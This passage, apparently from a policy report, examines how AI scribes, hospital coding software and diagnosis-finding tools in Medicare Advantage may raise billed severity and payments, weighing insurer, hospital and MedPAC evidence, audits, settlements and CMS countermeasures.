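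Dai and colleagues give no comparison group for any of these results. Vendors are also more likely to publicize their most successful customers than their average ones. Still, vendors publish the figures they think will persuade buyers. Dai and colleagues observe that companies once sold scribes mainly as a way to save doctors time and now advertise revenue too. They suggest this changed because one company gives its scribe to doctors for free, so others need something besides transcription to charge for.

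The other independent estimate is closer to UCSF's. Particle News describes a study in *JAMA* whose exploratory analyses linked scribes to about 0.49 more visits a week and $167 more revenue a month per clinician, or about $2,000 a year. The increase in visits is about two a month, which would bring in $190 at Medicare's rates if they were low-complexity. The extra visits could therefore account for all of the added revenue, without any change in billed severity.

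### Hospital stays

The most widely cited evidence on hospitals comes from insurers. Blue Health Intelligence analyzes data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover about one in three Americans. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) uses the member insurers' hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. It includes only payment groups divided by severity and counts a stay as complex if the hospital billed for a lesser or major complication.

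The share of complex stays rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent at the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the rest. Wennberg and colleagues argue that such a large difference suggests changes in documentation and coding, because patients are unlikely to have become sicker so much faster at some hospitals than at others.

Sorting hospitals by growth guarantees that the top group will look unusual. A hospital needed only 500 admissions over the three years to be included, or about 42 a quarter. At that size, chance alone typically moves a quarterly share near 50 percent about 8 points from its true value. Some small hospitals would have joined the fastest-growing tenth because they happened to have a low first quarter and a high last one. But most of the group's increase is probably real, because luck of that kind would leave the quarters in between fairly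 flat, and the group's share fell only once in eleven quarterly steps.

The fast-growing hospitals also began 4.4 points below the others. If they had been leaving real complications off their bills, better software or more careful staff would have closed that gap. But they finished 4.4 points above the others, so catching up explains only part of the rise, unless their patients were sicker all along.

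#### Whether these hospitals used AI

Wennberg and colleagues didn't know which hospitals in their data used AI, so they inferred its role from press releases and two surveys. In one survey, nearly 33 percent of American hospitals reported using generative AI in 2024. In the other, which had 43 nonprofit respondents, 60 percent were testing or using AI scribes and 45 percent were doing the same with software that assigns codes by itself.

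The same surveys weaken the argument. If a third of hospitals used generative AI, they can't all belong to the fastest-growing tenth. Assuming the hospitals in the study were typical, at least a quarter of the slower-growing ones must have used it too. Some of that AI may have had nothing to do with billing, but using AI doesn't guarantee a jump in complex stays.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the increase to AI. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before much adoption, and 2024 and 2025 as years of heavier use. But complex stays at the fast-growing hospitals had already reached 54.2 percent by the last quarter of 2023, so more than half of the increase came before the tools were assumed to be common. AI may have accelerated a change already under way, or these hospitals may have adopted it early. Knowing when each hospital switched on its software would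 help to settle this.

#### Whether the patients were sicker

The American Hospital Association, whose members collect the money in dispute, says that hospital patients really are sicker. It points to an aging population, more chronic disease and simpler care moving out of hospitals. Moving simpler care out can raise the share of complex stays even if nobody's health or coding changes. If a hospital has 50 complex stays and 50 simple ones, and surgeons start sending 8 of the simple patients home the same day, the complex share rises from 50 percent to 54 percent (50 of 92).

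That could explain most of the increase at the slower-growing hospitals, which would have needed to lose about 16 percent of their simple stays. The fast-growing hospitals would have needed to lose about 41 percent in less than three years, which is hard to believe.

The association also cites a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index averages DRG weights, so it would rise whether patients became sicker or hospitals coded more aggressively.

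The insurers' cost estimates have the same weakness in the other direction. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that increase to coding intensity. They calculated what stays would have cost if the mix of complex and simple stays had remained as it was in 2022 and 2023. Their method therefore counts anything that changed the mix as coding, including a shift to same-day surgery. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher…* reports that about $2.3 billion in spending "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding, including at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. Wennberg and colleagues analyzed only inpatient claims, so their study doesn't support the outpatient figure, which is most of the total.

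### Anemia after childbirth

Births are a better test because hospitals haven't been moving them to outpatient clinics and population aging has little effect on them. Wennberg and colleagues examined acute anemia from blood loss, which they call postpartum anemia when it follows childbirth. The diagnosis counts as a complication and can raise the hospital's payment. Mothers with severe anemia often need blood transfusions, which are reliably recorded in claims.

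The researchers grouped hospitals by whether the share of maternity patients with this code had grown by at least 30 percent. The last column below divides the transfusion rate by the rate of coded anemia.

| Hospitals | Quarter | Patients coded with anemia | Patients given a transfusion | Transfusions per 100 coded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in the code | Spring 2022 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 20 |
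| Fast growth in the code | Early 2025 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 10 |
| Little or no growth | Spring 2022 | 7.9% | 1.1% | 14 |
| Little or no growth | Early 2025 | 8.2% | 1.1% | 13 |

The researchers grouped hospitals by growth in the code, not by transfusions, so the tripling of coded anemia is partly a result of that grouping. Comparing the two columns is more informative than the tripling alone. Transfusions, which Wennberg and colleagues describe as relatively flat, rose by half at the hospitals where use of the code grew fast, but they started from a very low level and grew far less than the code.

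The ratios suggest that both sides are partly right. In 2022 the fast-growing hospitals coded anemia about half as often as the others but gave nearly three-quarters as many transfusions, so they were probably missing real cases. In 2025, at the other hospitals' ratio of coded anemia to transfusions, the fast-growing hospitals' transfusion rate of 1.2 percent would correspond to a coded anemia rate of about 9 percent, but they reported 12.3 percent. By this rough estimate, about 5 points of the 8.3-point increase since 2022 could be correction or a real change in patients, leaving about 3 unexplained. The estimate assumes that the slower-growing hospitals code correctly and that doctors at both groups of hospitals transfuse for the same reasons.

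Shawn Stack of HFMA, the association for health care finance staff, gives the hospital side's answer in its *Payer study* (2026). He argues that doctors treat many cases of postpartum anemia with iron, medication or observation, so "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis." He is right, because transfusion is a proxy for severe anemia, and hospitals may also report a milder case if someone acted on it. Claims data are a poor guide to whether anyone did, because routine blood tests and iron tablets seldom appear as separate items on an inpatient bill.

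The sudden growth may also have a cause other than AI. Many hospitals employ documentation specialists, who read charts and ask doctors to record diagnoses they have left out. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that not all documentation departments review maternity cases, but those that do often record this kind of anemia, especially after cesarean births. A hospital whose specialists began reviewing maternity cases could therefore see a sharp rise in its use of the code without buying any software.

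#### The audit

One insurer went further and audited the charts of maternity cases at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers for growth in complex coding. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity admissions with the anemia code rose from 2.9 percent to 23.5 percent. The insurer's staff, working with its own board-certified obstetrician, found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria.

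If the audited cases were typical, fewer than one in five of that 23.5 percent, or less than 4.7 percent of the system's maternity patients, met the criteria for anemia. Most of the new codes would then be unsupported by that standard, even if the hospitals had missed cases in 2022. This is the most direct evidence of false coding in the dispute.

The insurer's audit covered only one hospital system, and that system was an extreme case. The insurer saves money when a diagnosis fails an audit, and Wennberg and colleagues don't say how many charts the obstetrician reviewed or by what criteria. Doctors use different cutoffs for anemia after childbirth, so a strict reviewer would reject cases that another doctor would accept. For comparison, the insurer could have audited a hospital with ordinary growth or the same system's charts from before the increase, but it did neither. The account also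 doesn't establish that software suggested the codes.

This one code involves fairly little money. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that it added $22 million to maternity spending over the period they studied, but the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives that sum as the cost for a single year.

### The $942 million estimate

In September 2026 the association published a larger estimate, which Niasse (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. The association estimated that more intense billing of hospital stays cost Blue Cross companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for about 70 percent of this, or $653 million. The total is less than $5 a year for each of the more than 100 million people these companies insure.

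This time the association used surgery as an example. Among patients who had major bowel operations, recorded cases of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and cases of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. Anemia diagnoses also rose, though transfusions did not. The association argues that software is well suited to finding secondary diagnoses because some can come from a single laboratory value, like Mrs. Dunn's low sodium. That explanation fits excess acid, which shows up in a blood test, better than partial blockage, which doctors normally diagnose from symptoms and scans. Software could still find a blockage in a scan report or a nurse's note.

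The headline on Niasse's article attributes the whole sum to AI, but the association's staff are more careful. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report, quotes Luke Chalker, the association's head of data science, as saying that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI was "playing a role." His colleague Razia Hashmi asked why two hospitals with similar patients would diverge. In Muoio (2026), *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Hashmi allowed that "there may be an element of correct coding there" but considered technology-assisted upcoding more likely. The association doesn't name the hospitals or their vendors, and it hasn't shown that any particular diagnosis was improper. It also has no comparison group of hospitals known not to use AI, so the $942 million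 measures growth in billed severity from every cause.

Vendors say that their tools correct years of poor documentation and that the fault lies with the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Their sales depend on hospitals believing that money is missing from their bills, but Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, partly agrees with them. He told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and had gone unrecorded (corrected undercoding), while others "clinically just don't really matter" and still raise the payment (idle coding).

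Fortune (2026) describes a report on medical spending that ranked AI first among new pressures on costs but found that labor and supplies still account for more of the increase.

### What the added spending buys

Even an accurate bill can be a poor use of money if the patient gets the same care as before at a higher price. Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota discussed the use of scribes for billing in *JAMA Health Forum* in January 2026. Neprash told NIHCM, which funds health policy research, that policymakers need to know whether any added spending represents "high-value care, upcoding, or something in between."

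Some of the extra billing in these studies may reflect care that helps patients. When a UCSF doctor sees four more patients in five weeks, those patients might get appointments sooner. A mother whose anemia appears in her record may get iron tablets and a follow-up blood test, and her next obstetrician will know to watch for bleeding. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that fuller records could lead doctors to treat chronic illness earlier. But a correct diagnosis that doesn't change anyone's treatment only moves money to the hospital from the people who pay premiums and taxes.

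Neither insurers nor hospitals are well placed to judge this. An insurer that calls new diagnoses worthless can justify paying less for them, and some insurers already reduce claims automatically. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers describe their members as sicker when that raises the insurers' own payments, and as healthier when hospitals send a bill. Neprash told NIHCM that payers have tools to fight upcoding but clinicians dislike these tools, and that the alternative may be to pass higher spending on to consumers and taxpayers.

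### A trial that could settle it

Nong and Neprash have NIHCM funding to study AI scribes using several nationwide sets of claims. The study will cover visit volume, diagnoses, the share of high-level visits, and spending in total and per visit. It should show whether the UCSF results hold elsewhere. But claims contain only what providers billed, so the study can't determine whether the bills were right.

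A randomized trial with recordings could test whether AI scribes raise billed visit levels and whether the care supports those levels. Suppose a health system has 600 doctors who want a scribe. It randomly assigns 200 to wait for one, 200 to use a scribe that only drafts notes, and 200 to use the same scribe with billing-code suggestions turned on. With the patients' consent, it records visits in all three groups. The doctors without a scribe never see their recordings or any draft note. Independent coders who don't know which group a visit came from then listen to a random sample, read the rest of the chart, and decide which visit level the care supports.

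The trial must record visits with the doctors who have no scribe. If coders had only the written notes, they would miss undercoding in that group because they couldn't see the care that doctors failed to write down. In the other groups, they might accept care that appears in the note but never took place. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of recordings against signed notes as a safeguard, and the trial would use the same comparison to measure both kinds of error.

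These invented results show how to read it:

| Group | Visits billed at 99214 or higher | Visits that support it |
|---|---|---|
| No scribe | 45% | 50% |
| Scribe that drafts notes | 49% | 50% |
| Scribe that also suggests codes | 55% | 50% |

Here half of the visits in each of the three groups support a higher level, so the patients and the care are the same. The plain scribe corrects most of the undercoding. The code suggestions push billing 5 points beyond what the visits support, but a before-and-after study of the third group would have shown only the 10-point rise, not how much of it was overbilling. If the share of visits supporting a higher level (the right-hand column) had also risen, doctors would have been doing more complex work. The researchers should also count errors in each direction, because overbilled and underbilled visits could cancel out and leave a correct average.

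The coders would be the weakest part of the trial. Experts often disagree about visit levels, as Oracle's work on ProFees showed, and they can't tell from a recording whether the question about Mrs. Dunn's pills was medical care or politeness. At least two coders should grade each visit separately, and the researchers should report how often the coders disagree.

A company with many hospitals could test hospital coding AI by randomly choosing which ones install it first. Reviewers would check each added diagnosis against clinical criteria agreed in advance, using charts from before and after installation with the dates removed. For postpartum anemia, for example, they would look up the blood counts and check whether the results led anyone to give iron or order another test.

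Health systems can run trials of scribes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes one that began in October 2024, after a preparatory phase with 20 providers and 8,527 visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews research on scribes in emergency departments, including two randomized trials. The review's six themes, which range from doctors' workload to patients' trust, do not include billing.

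## Payment by recorded diagnosis: risk adjustment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage pays insurers by capitation, which reformers often propose as a remedy for the problems of fee-for-service. These payments will reach a projected $615 billion in 2026, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). The sum for each member depends on recorded diagnoses, so the insurers that accuse hospitals of exaggerating sickness also collect more when their own members look sicker on paper. Software that finds diagnoses can therefore earn an insurer a great deal without changing anyone's care.

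### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Suppose Medicare paid $12,000 a year for every member. An insurer would make $8,000 on a man who needs $4,000 of care and lose $28,000 on a woman who needs $40,000. Medicare therefore predicts each member's cost from age, sex and recorded illnesses. For most members in 2027, the calculation is

payment = base rate × (raw score ÷ 1.079) × (1 − 0.059)

The raw score is the sum of a weight for the member's age and sex, a weight for each category of illness, and extra weights for some combinations. Dividing by 1.079 keeps the average score at 1 in traditional Medicare, the fee-for-service program that the government runs itself. The 5.9 percent cut is meant to offset insurers' heavier coding of diagnoses. The base rate varies with the county and the insurer's bid.

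The table shows how much a diagnosis of heart failure would add to Medicare's payment to Mrs. Dunn's plan. She is 78, has diabetes, lives at home and does not have Medicaid. The table uses the weights that CMS (2023) published, which still apply in 2027, and an invented base rate of $12,000.

| | Weight | Worth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 75 to 79 | 0.465 | $4,866 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 | $1,737 |
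| Heart failure | 0.360 | $3,767 |
| Having both illnesses | 0.112 | $1,172 |
| Total | 1.103 | $11,543 |

Without heart failure, her insurer receives $6,604. The one added diagnosis brings in about $4,940 more, or roughly 120 times what her doctor gains by billing a visit one level higher. (The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Insurers must report each patient's diagnoses to Medicare again every year. Payments for 2027 depend on diagnoses from care in 2026, which insurers have until at least January 31, 2028, to submit, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). If nobody records Mrs. Dunn's diabetes in 2026, her insurer loses $1,737, although she will have diabetes for life. The insurer can search her charts for missed diagnoses for more than a year after her last visit of 2026.

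Medicare's formula is a prediction model. CMS estimated its weights from traditional Medicare patients' diagnoses in 2018 and their spending in 2019, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. Like the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the formula predicts cost, but the insurer being paid also supplies its inputs. In traditional Medicare, diagnoses don't affect most payments to providers, so a doctor who records heart failure is usually treating it. An insurer that searches years of old charts will also find milder cases, which cost less than the formula predicts, so it can be overpaid even when the diagnosis is correct. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because CMS measured the link between diagnosis and cost among patients whose diagnoses had little effect on payment, then applied it where a diagnosis adds thousands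 of dollars.

The weights can also change for reasons that have little to do with sickness. An update that CMS proposed for 2027 would have raised the weights for skin conditions by 42.9 percent, largely because traditional Medicare had been spending heavily on skin substitutes, a costly wound covering. When CMS recalculated with the price of these products reduced by 90 percent, the increase shrank to 9.5 percent.

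### Software that looks for diagnoses

Insurers and the medical groups they work with find diagnoses in several ways. In a chart review, staff or software reread the records of past visits. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*, from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that insurers sometimes use AI for this, and that chart reviews raise payment for one in six members by adding diagnoses that appear on no record of a doctor's visit. In a health risk assessment, often done at home, a clinician asks about a member's illnesses and medicines. Insurers often offer members rewards for taking part. Other software prompts doctors during ordinary visits. Language models can support all three methods because they can read a whole record, including letters from specialists that earlier programs handled badly.

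A program of this kind might process Mrs. Dunn's record as follows:

1. It gathers several years of notes, prescriptions and test results.
2. It looks for signs of each illness that raises payment, such as a heart ultrasound that showed weak pumping.
3. It estimates the probability that the record supports each diagnosis.
4. It removes the diagnoses that someone has already reported this year.
5. It ranks the rest and sends the top ones to a coder or to her doctor.

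The ranking is an operating goal that the insurer can choose. Suppose the software gives Mrs. Dunn a 30 percent chance of heart failure and a 90 percent chance of moderate kidney disease, which has a weight of 0.127. Ranked by probability, kidney disease comes first. Ranked by expected revenue, heart failure does:

0.3 × $4,940 = $1,482, but 0.9 × $1,329 = $1,196

The search can help patients. If Mrs. Dunn has untreated heart failure, a prompt could lead her doctor to prescribe medication. Severe diabetic eye disease has a weight of 0.336, worth about $3,500 a year in this example, so her insurer has an extra reason to get her retinas checked. But the insurer is paid for a diagnosis even if she never gets the treatment she needs to benefit from it.

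#### Adding and deleting

The same software that proposes adding an unreported diagnosis when the record strongly supports it could also propose deleting reported diagnoses that the record barely supports. Both proposals come from the same probability estimate, so a developer needs no new technology to find diagnoses to delete.

Insurers have shown far more interest in adding diagnoses than in deleting them. In 2019 the HHS inspector general found that more than 99 percent of the chart reviews it examined added diagnoses. Those reviews predate today's language models, and nobody appears to have published a similar count for newer tools, but the incentive is the same. A vendor that takes a share of added revenue, as DxID allegedly did, earns nothing from a deletion, and the insurer loses money on it.

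Penalties may not be enough to change that calculation. If Mrs. Dunn's insurer knowingly keeps a false heart failure diagnosis, it gains $4,940 and risks owing three times as much under the False Claims Act. Leaving aside the separate penalty for each claim, the insurer can expect to profit from keeping the money whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three. The law requires it to return the money whatever the odds, but a product manager deciding what to build next may never have to consider whether to return it.

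#### Diagnoses without care

The inspector general also looked for diagnoses that no other care seemed to support. In 2019 it estimated that diagnoses found only in chart reviews had led to $6.7 billion in payments for 2017. Insurers had not linked the diagnoses behind $2.7 billion of this to any particular service. In 2024 it estimated that $7.5 billion in payments for 2023 came from diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments or in chart reviews linked to them. Home assessments and their linked chart reviews accounted for almost two-thirds of that sum.

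These analyses used data that insurers submitted, not patients' charts, so they can't show how many of the diagnoses were false. The inspector general suggested that either Medicare paid for illnesses the patients didn't have, or the patients had them and went a year without any recorded treatment. The second possibility would be worse for the patients, and would also mean that the insurer had identified a serious illness and collected money for it without getting them care.

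### How much higher the same person scores

Private insurers' members have higher risk scores than similar people in traditional Medicare, but they may be sicker. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by studying everyone on Medicare in a county together, using data from 2006 to 2011. For example, a county might have 1,000 people on Medicare with an average score of 1.00, and 100 of them might switch to private insurers. If neither health nor coding changes, the county's average stays at 1.00, however sick the people who switched were. If it rises to 1.01, the total score has gone up by 10, or 0.10 for each person who switched.

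Geruso and Layton concluded that the same person would have a risk score 6 to 16 percent higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare. Their estimate would be too high if people in counties with fast-growing private enrollment were also getting sicker for some other reason. They also found heavier coding where insurers and providers were more closely integrated, which makes sense because the insurer receives the payment but a doctor usually has to write the diagnosis.

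MedPAC makes a newer estimate by comparing full risk scores with scores based on demographic facts such as age and sex. In simplified form, with PI for private insurers and TM for traditional Medicare,

coding difference = (PI full score ÷ PI demographic score) ÷ (TM full score ÷ TM demographic score) − 1

By this method, coding raised private scores by about 14 percent in 2024 and will raise them by about 10 percent in 2026. After the 5.9 percent cut, about 4 percent remains, which costs Medicare $22 billion. Another $57 billion comes from favorable selection: private insurers attract people who cost less than their scores predict, even before the insurer manages their care. Overall, MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay $76 billion more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in the traditional program. Everyone in Medicare pays part of this through higher premiums, at about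 $175 a person. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade* extends MedPAC's figures and attributes $470 billion of overpayment from 2026 to 2035 to coding.

#### The insurers' objections

MedPAC's method adjusts for demographics and then attributes all of the remaining difference in scores to coding, as MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a conference presentation. This overstates coding if private insurers attract people who are sicker than others of their age, because the method counts their illnesses as coding. Geruso and Layton used a method that doesn't have this problem and found a difference of similar size, though in much older data.

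The insurers' trade group AHIP (2025) also argued that CMS had "effectively rebutted" MedPAC by keeping the cut at 5.9 percent, the minimum the law allows. CMS kept the cut at the minimum again for 2027 and stated that this was sufficient. These decisions give the insurers some support, but CMS has never gone above the minimum, and when a commenter asked about the method behind its annual analysis, CMS promised only to keep talking with interested parties.

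*MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at just 1.5 to 2 percent. If that is the difference left after the cut, Medicare still overpays by roughly $8 billion to $11 billion a year, based on MedPAC's ratio of dollars to percentage points. If it is the difference before the cut, the cut is too large and underpays insurers for coding.

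A third defense is that private insurers record real illnesses that traditional Medicare misses. MedPAC accepts that this is one cause, along with fraud. But as the USC Schaeffer Center explains, MedPAC estimates how much more Medicare pays than it would if the same people were in the traditional program, and an accurate extra diagnosis raises that amount as much as a false one. As with the $14.6 billion estimate for hospitals, only part of the $22 billion is upcoding, and the size of that part is unknown.

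The differences in risk scores among insurers are harder to explain by sickness alone. In 2024, eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare's, while 16 percent of members belonged to plans whose extra coding was less than the cut meant to offset it. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that supports lower payments, cites MedPAC's finding that chart reviews and health risk assessments account for about half of coding intensity. Looking for diagnoses clearly raises insurers' scores, but none of these estimates separates diagnoses found by AI from those found by human reviewers.

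### Medicare's countermoves

#### The cut for everyone

The across-the-board cut is simple, but it applies the same 5.9 percent reduction to careful and aggressive insurers. An insurer whose scores are x percent too high is paid (1 + x/100) × 0.941 times the correct amount.

| Scores compared with traditional Medicare | Payment after the cut |
|---|---|
| The same | 5.9% too low |
| 6.3% higher | About right |
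| 10% higher | 3.5% too high |
| 20% higher | 12.9% too high |

An insurer that codes no more than doctors in traditional Medicare is underpaid, while its most aggressive competitor can use the extra money from coding more to offer dental care or lower premiums and attract that insurer's members. HMP Global Learning Network quotes MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran as saying that the system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game." Several commenters asked CMS to make larger cuts for insurers that code more, but CMS kept the uniform cut.

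Dividing by 1.079 has a similar effect. When doctors in traditional Medicare record more diagnoses, CMS divides every private insurer's scores by a larger number. CMS saw coding intensity rise in traditional Medicare between 2019 and 2024, while providers were adopting new technology and more of them were joining value-based contracts. If ambient scribes keep raising scores in traditional Medicare, a private insurer may need coding AI just to maintain its payments.

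#### The revised model

CMS had more success when it changed which diagnoses count. It phased in a revised model, V28, between 2024 and 2026. V28 has 115 categories of illness, up from 86, but the number of diagnosis codes that raise payment fell from 9,797 to 7,770, according to a summary from the insurer Humana. CMS removed several diagnoses that insurers and traditional Medicare recorded very differently, according to *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*, from Georgetown's Center on Health Insurance Reforms. V28 also gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, so an insurer gains nothing by moving Mrs. Dunn's diabetes to a more severe category.

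MedPAC estimates that V28 reduced coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in. Mainly because of this reduction and newer data showing slower growth in risk scores, its estimate of total overpayment fell from 20 percent for 2025 to 14 percent for 2026. The money insurers receive for extra benefits reached a record, although they had warned that members would suffer. Arnold Ventures cites evidence that insurers absorbed more than three-quarters of the lost revenue.

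The improvement may not last. MedPAC warns that insurers may adapt to V28, and Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* reports that at least one was still coding more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare during the phase-in. CMS (2026) expects private insurers' risk scores to rise another 2.45 percent in 2027 from the underlying coding trend. The correction for rising scores in traditional Medicare is based on growth of about 1.6 percent a year, so insurers would still gain a little.

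CMS had planned to update the weights again for 2027. After receiving a record number of comments on its proposals, nearly 47,000, it dropped the update to give insurers more time to adjust to V28. The average payment increase for 2027 rose from a proposed 0.09 percent to a final 2.48 percent, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* attributes most of the change to that decision.

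#### Audits

CMS also checks samples of diagnoses against medical records, and the share it confirms can vary widely by illness. In its audits for 2024 of a different federal program, which covers insurance that people buy for themselves, CMS confirmed 87 percent of heart failure diagnoses but only 46 percent in a group that includes colorectal and kidney cancers. One likely reason is that coders record a cancer as current after the patient has recovered from it.

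Audits deter little if the payer can recover money only for the errors it finds. Suppose an insurer with 50,000 members collects an average of $100 per member from unsupported diagnoses, or $5 million. An audit of 200 members would recover about $20,000. Applying the sample's error rate to all the members would recover the full $5 million. CMS adopted a rule in 2023 that allowed this extrapolation. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year, using software to flag unsupported diagnoses and about 2,000 human coders to check them. That September, a federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule on procedural grounds.

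The audit plan shows that software can look for diagnoses to delete when the organization running it saves money by deleting them.

#### Diagnoses from chart reviews alone

From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, which insurers submit without identifying the visit that each diagnosis came from. It will make an exception for members who switched from one private insurer to another, because the new insurer may not have the old one's visit records. Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023, and CMS could not match about 85 percent of them to visits by patient, provider and date. The diagnoses may still be correct, and CMS believes that most of these records should have been submitted as visits or could be linked to existing ones. But without a link, it can't check whether a clinician saw the patient about the illness.

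The rule affects a fairly small part of the problem. Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, cites an estimate that unlinked reviews raised average scores by 1.8 percent as of 2021, and questions how many of those diagnoses insurers will manage to submit another way. One commenter warned CMS that insurers could convert unlinked records into linked ones. Language models are well suited to matching a diagnosis in an old chart to a visit, so the rule may increase demand for them. The rule's effect on payments isn't known yet because payments under it don't begin until January.

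### The 2026 settlements and suits

Kaiser Permanente affiliates agreed in January to pay $556 million, the largest of the year's settlements. The government alleged that Kaiser searched patients' past records for diagnoses and pressed doctors to add them to their notes after visits, sometimes months later. In March, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over similar claims about unsupported diagnoses. Kaiser and CVS, which owns Aetna, admitted no wrongdoing, according to California Insider. *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports a smaller case from August, in which the home care company allegedly submitted unsupported diagnoses through its contracts with Cigna and Humana.

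The American Hospital Association also cites a suit Massachusetts filed against UnitedHealthcare in May. The suit concerns the state's Medicaid program, not Medicare, and alleges a loss of $100 million. Several states also pay Medicaid insurers by risk score, so those insurers have the same incentive.

No published account of these cases presents AI as the cause. The Kaiser allegations come closest because they involve systematic searches of patient records, but the alleged wrong was adding diagnoses that doctors had not dealt with at the visit. The alleged wrong was the same in the earlier cases against Independent Health and Complete Health. The government therefore does not need a new legal theory for AI that adds such diagnoses.

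### Capitation as a cure for volume

When Medicare first offered capitation to private insurers in 1985, it set their payments at 95 percent of what it spent in the traditional program, expecting them to be more efficient and to share the savings with taxpayers. MedPAC reports that private insurers as a whole have never cost Medicare less than the traditional program. Without favorable selection and coding, Medicare would pay them about $3 billion less in 2026, or about half a percent, than it would spend on similar people in traditional Medicare. Coding alone adds seven times that amount to Medicare's payments to insurers.

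Capitation removes the reward for extra visits and tests, but once the payer adjusts the payment for sickness, recorded sickness becomes the easiest thing to maximize. At the 2026 rates, preventing a hospital stay for uncomplicated pneumonia would save Mrs. Dunn's insurer about $4,600, if it pays hospitals what Medicare does. Recording a heart failure diagnosis would bring the insurer $4,940. To prevent the stay, software would have to help someone treat her earlier, but it might find the diagnosis just by searching her old records.

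## Payment for results: quality bonuses, penalties and the ACCESS model

A payer could pay directly for Mrs. Dunn's health instead of for her visits or her recorded diagnoses. Payers in the United States and Britain have tried this for over twenty years. Their experience is the best available guide to ACCESS, the Medicare program that in July 2026 began paying companies to bring patients' blood pressure, blood sugar, pain or depression under control.

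### What payers measure, and the software it calls for

A process measure records whether a provider did something that usually helps, such as checking a diabetic patient's eyes every year. Providers who earn bonuses for meeting these measures buy software that searches records for "care gaps", meaning recommended services a patient hasn't had. For Mrs. Dunn, the software might prompt the clinic to photograph her retinas. Or it might find that an optometrist already photographed them in March, and file that report. Either action closes the gap and earns the bonus, but filing the report adds no care.

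An outcome measure records what happened to the patient, such as death, readmission to hospital or a change in blood pressure. Blood pressure is itself a proxy, since people care about it mainly because it predicts strokes and heart attacks. Penalties for readmissions create demand for software that predicts which patients will come back. Payment for lower blood pressure creates demand for software that adjusts treatment, with or without a clinician approving each change.

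A total-spending target compares what a group of patients cost with a benchmark. In Medicare, these targets apply mainly to accountable care organizations (ACOs), groups of providers that share the savings when their patients cost less than expected. ACOs saved Medicare a record $2.5 billion in 2025, according to *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026). The benchmark depends partly on risk scores, so recorded diagnoses matter here too. ACOs want to know which patients will become expensive, but Obermeyer and colleagues showed that software that predicts cost can overlook sick people who get little care.

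### Medicare's readmission penalties

In 2010 Congress told Medicare to penalize hospitals whose patients returned too often within 30 days of discharge. The penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Medicare cuts a hospital's payments if more of its patients return than expected given their recorded illnesses.

The program looked like a success at first. Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016) found in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* that between 2007 and 2015 readmission rates fell from 21.5 to 17.8 percent for the penalized conditions and from 15.3 to 13.1 percent for others. Hospitals could have cheated by keeping returning patients "under observation", a status that doesn't count as an admission. Observation stays did rise, but the increases weren't largest at the hospitals where readmissions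 fell most.

Much of the improvement came from a change in how diagnoses were recorded. At about the time Congress acted, Medicare's electronic claims expanded from about 10 diagnoses to 25. Hospitals listed more diagnoses, so the same patients looked sicker and the adjusted readmission rate fell. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found that accounting for this change shrank the decline for the penalized conditions by 48 percent. Ibrahim, Dimick and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Coded Severity With Readmission Reduction*, attributed nearly two-thirds of the decline to higher coded severity.

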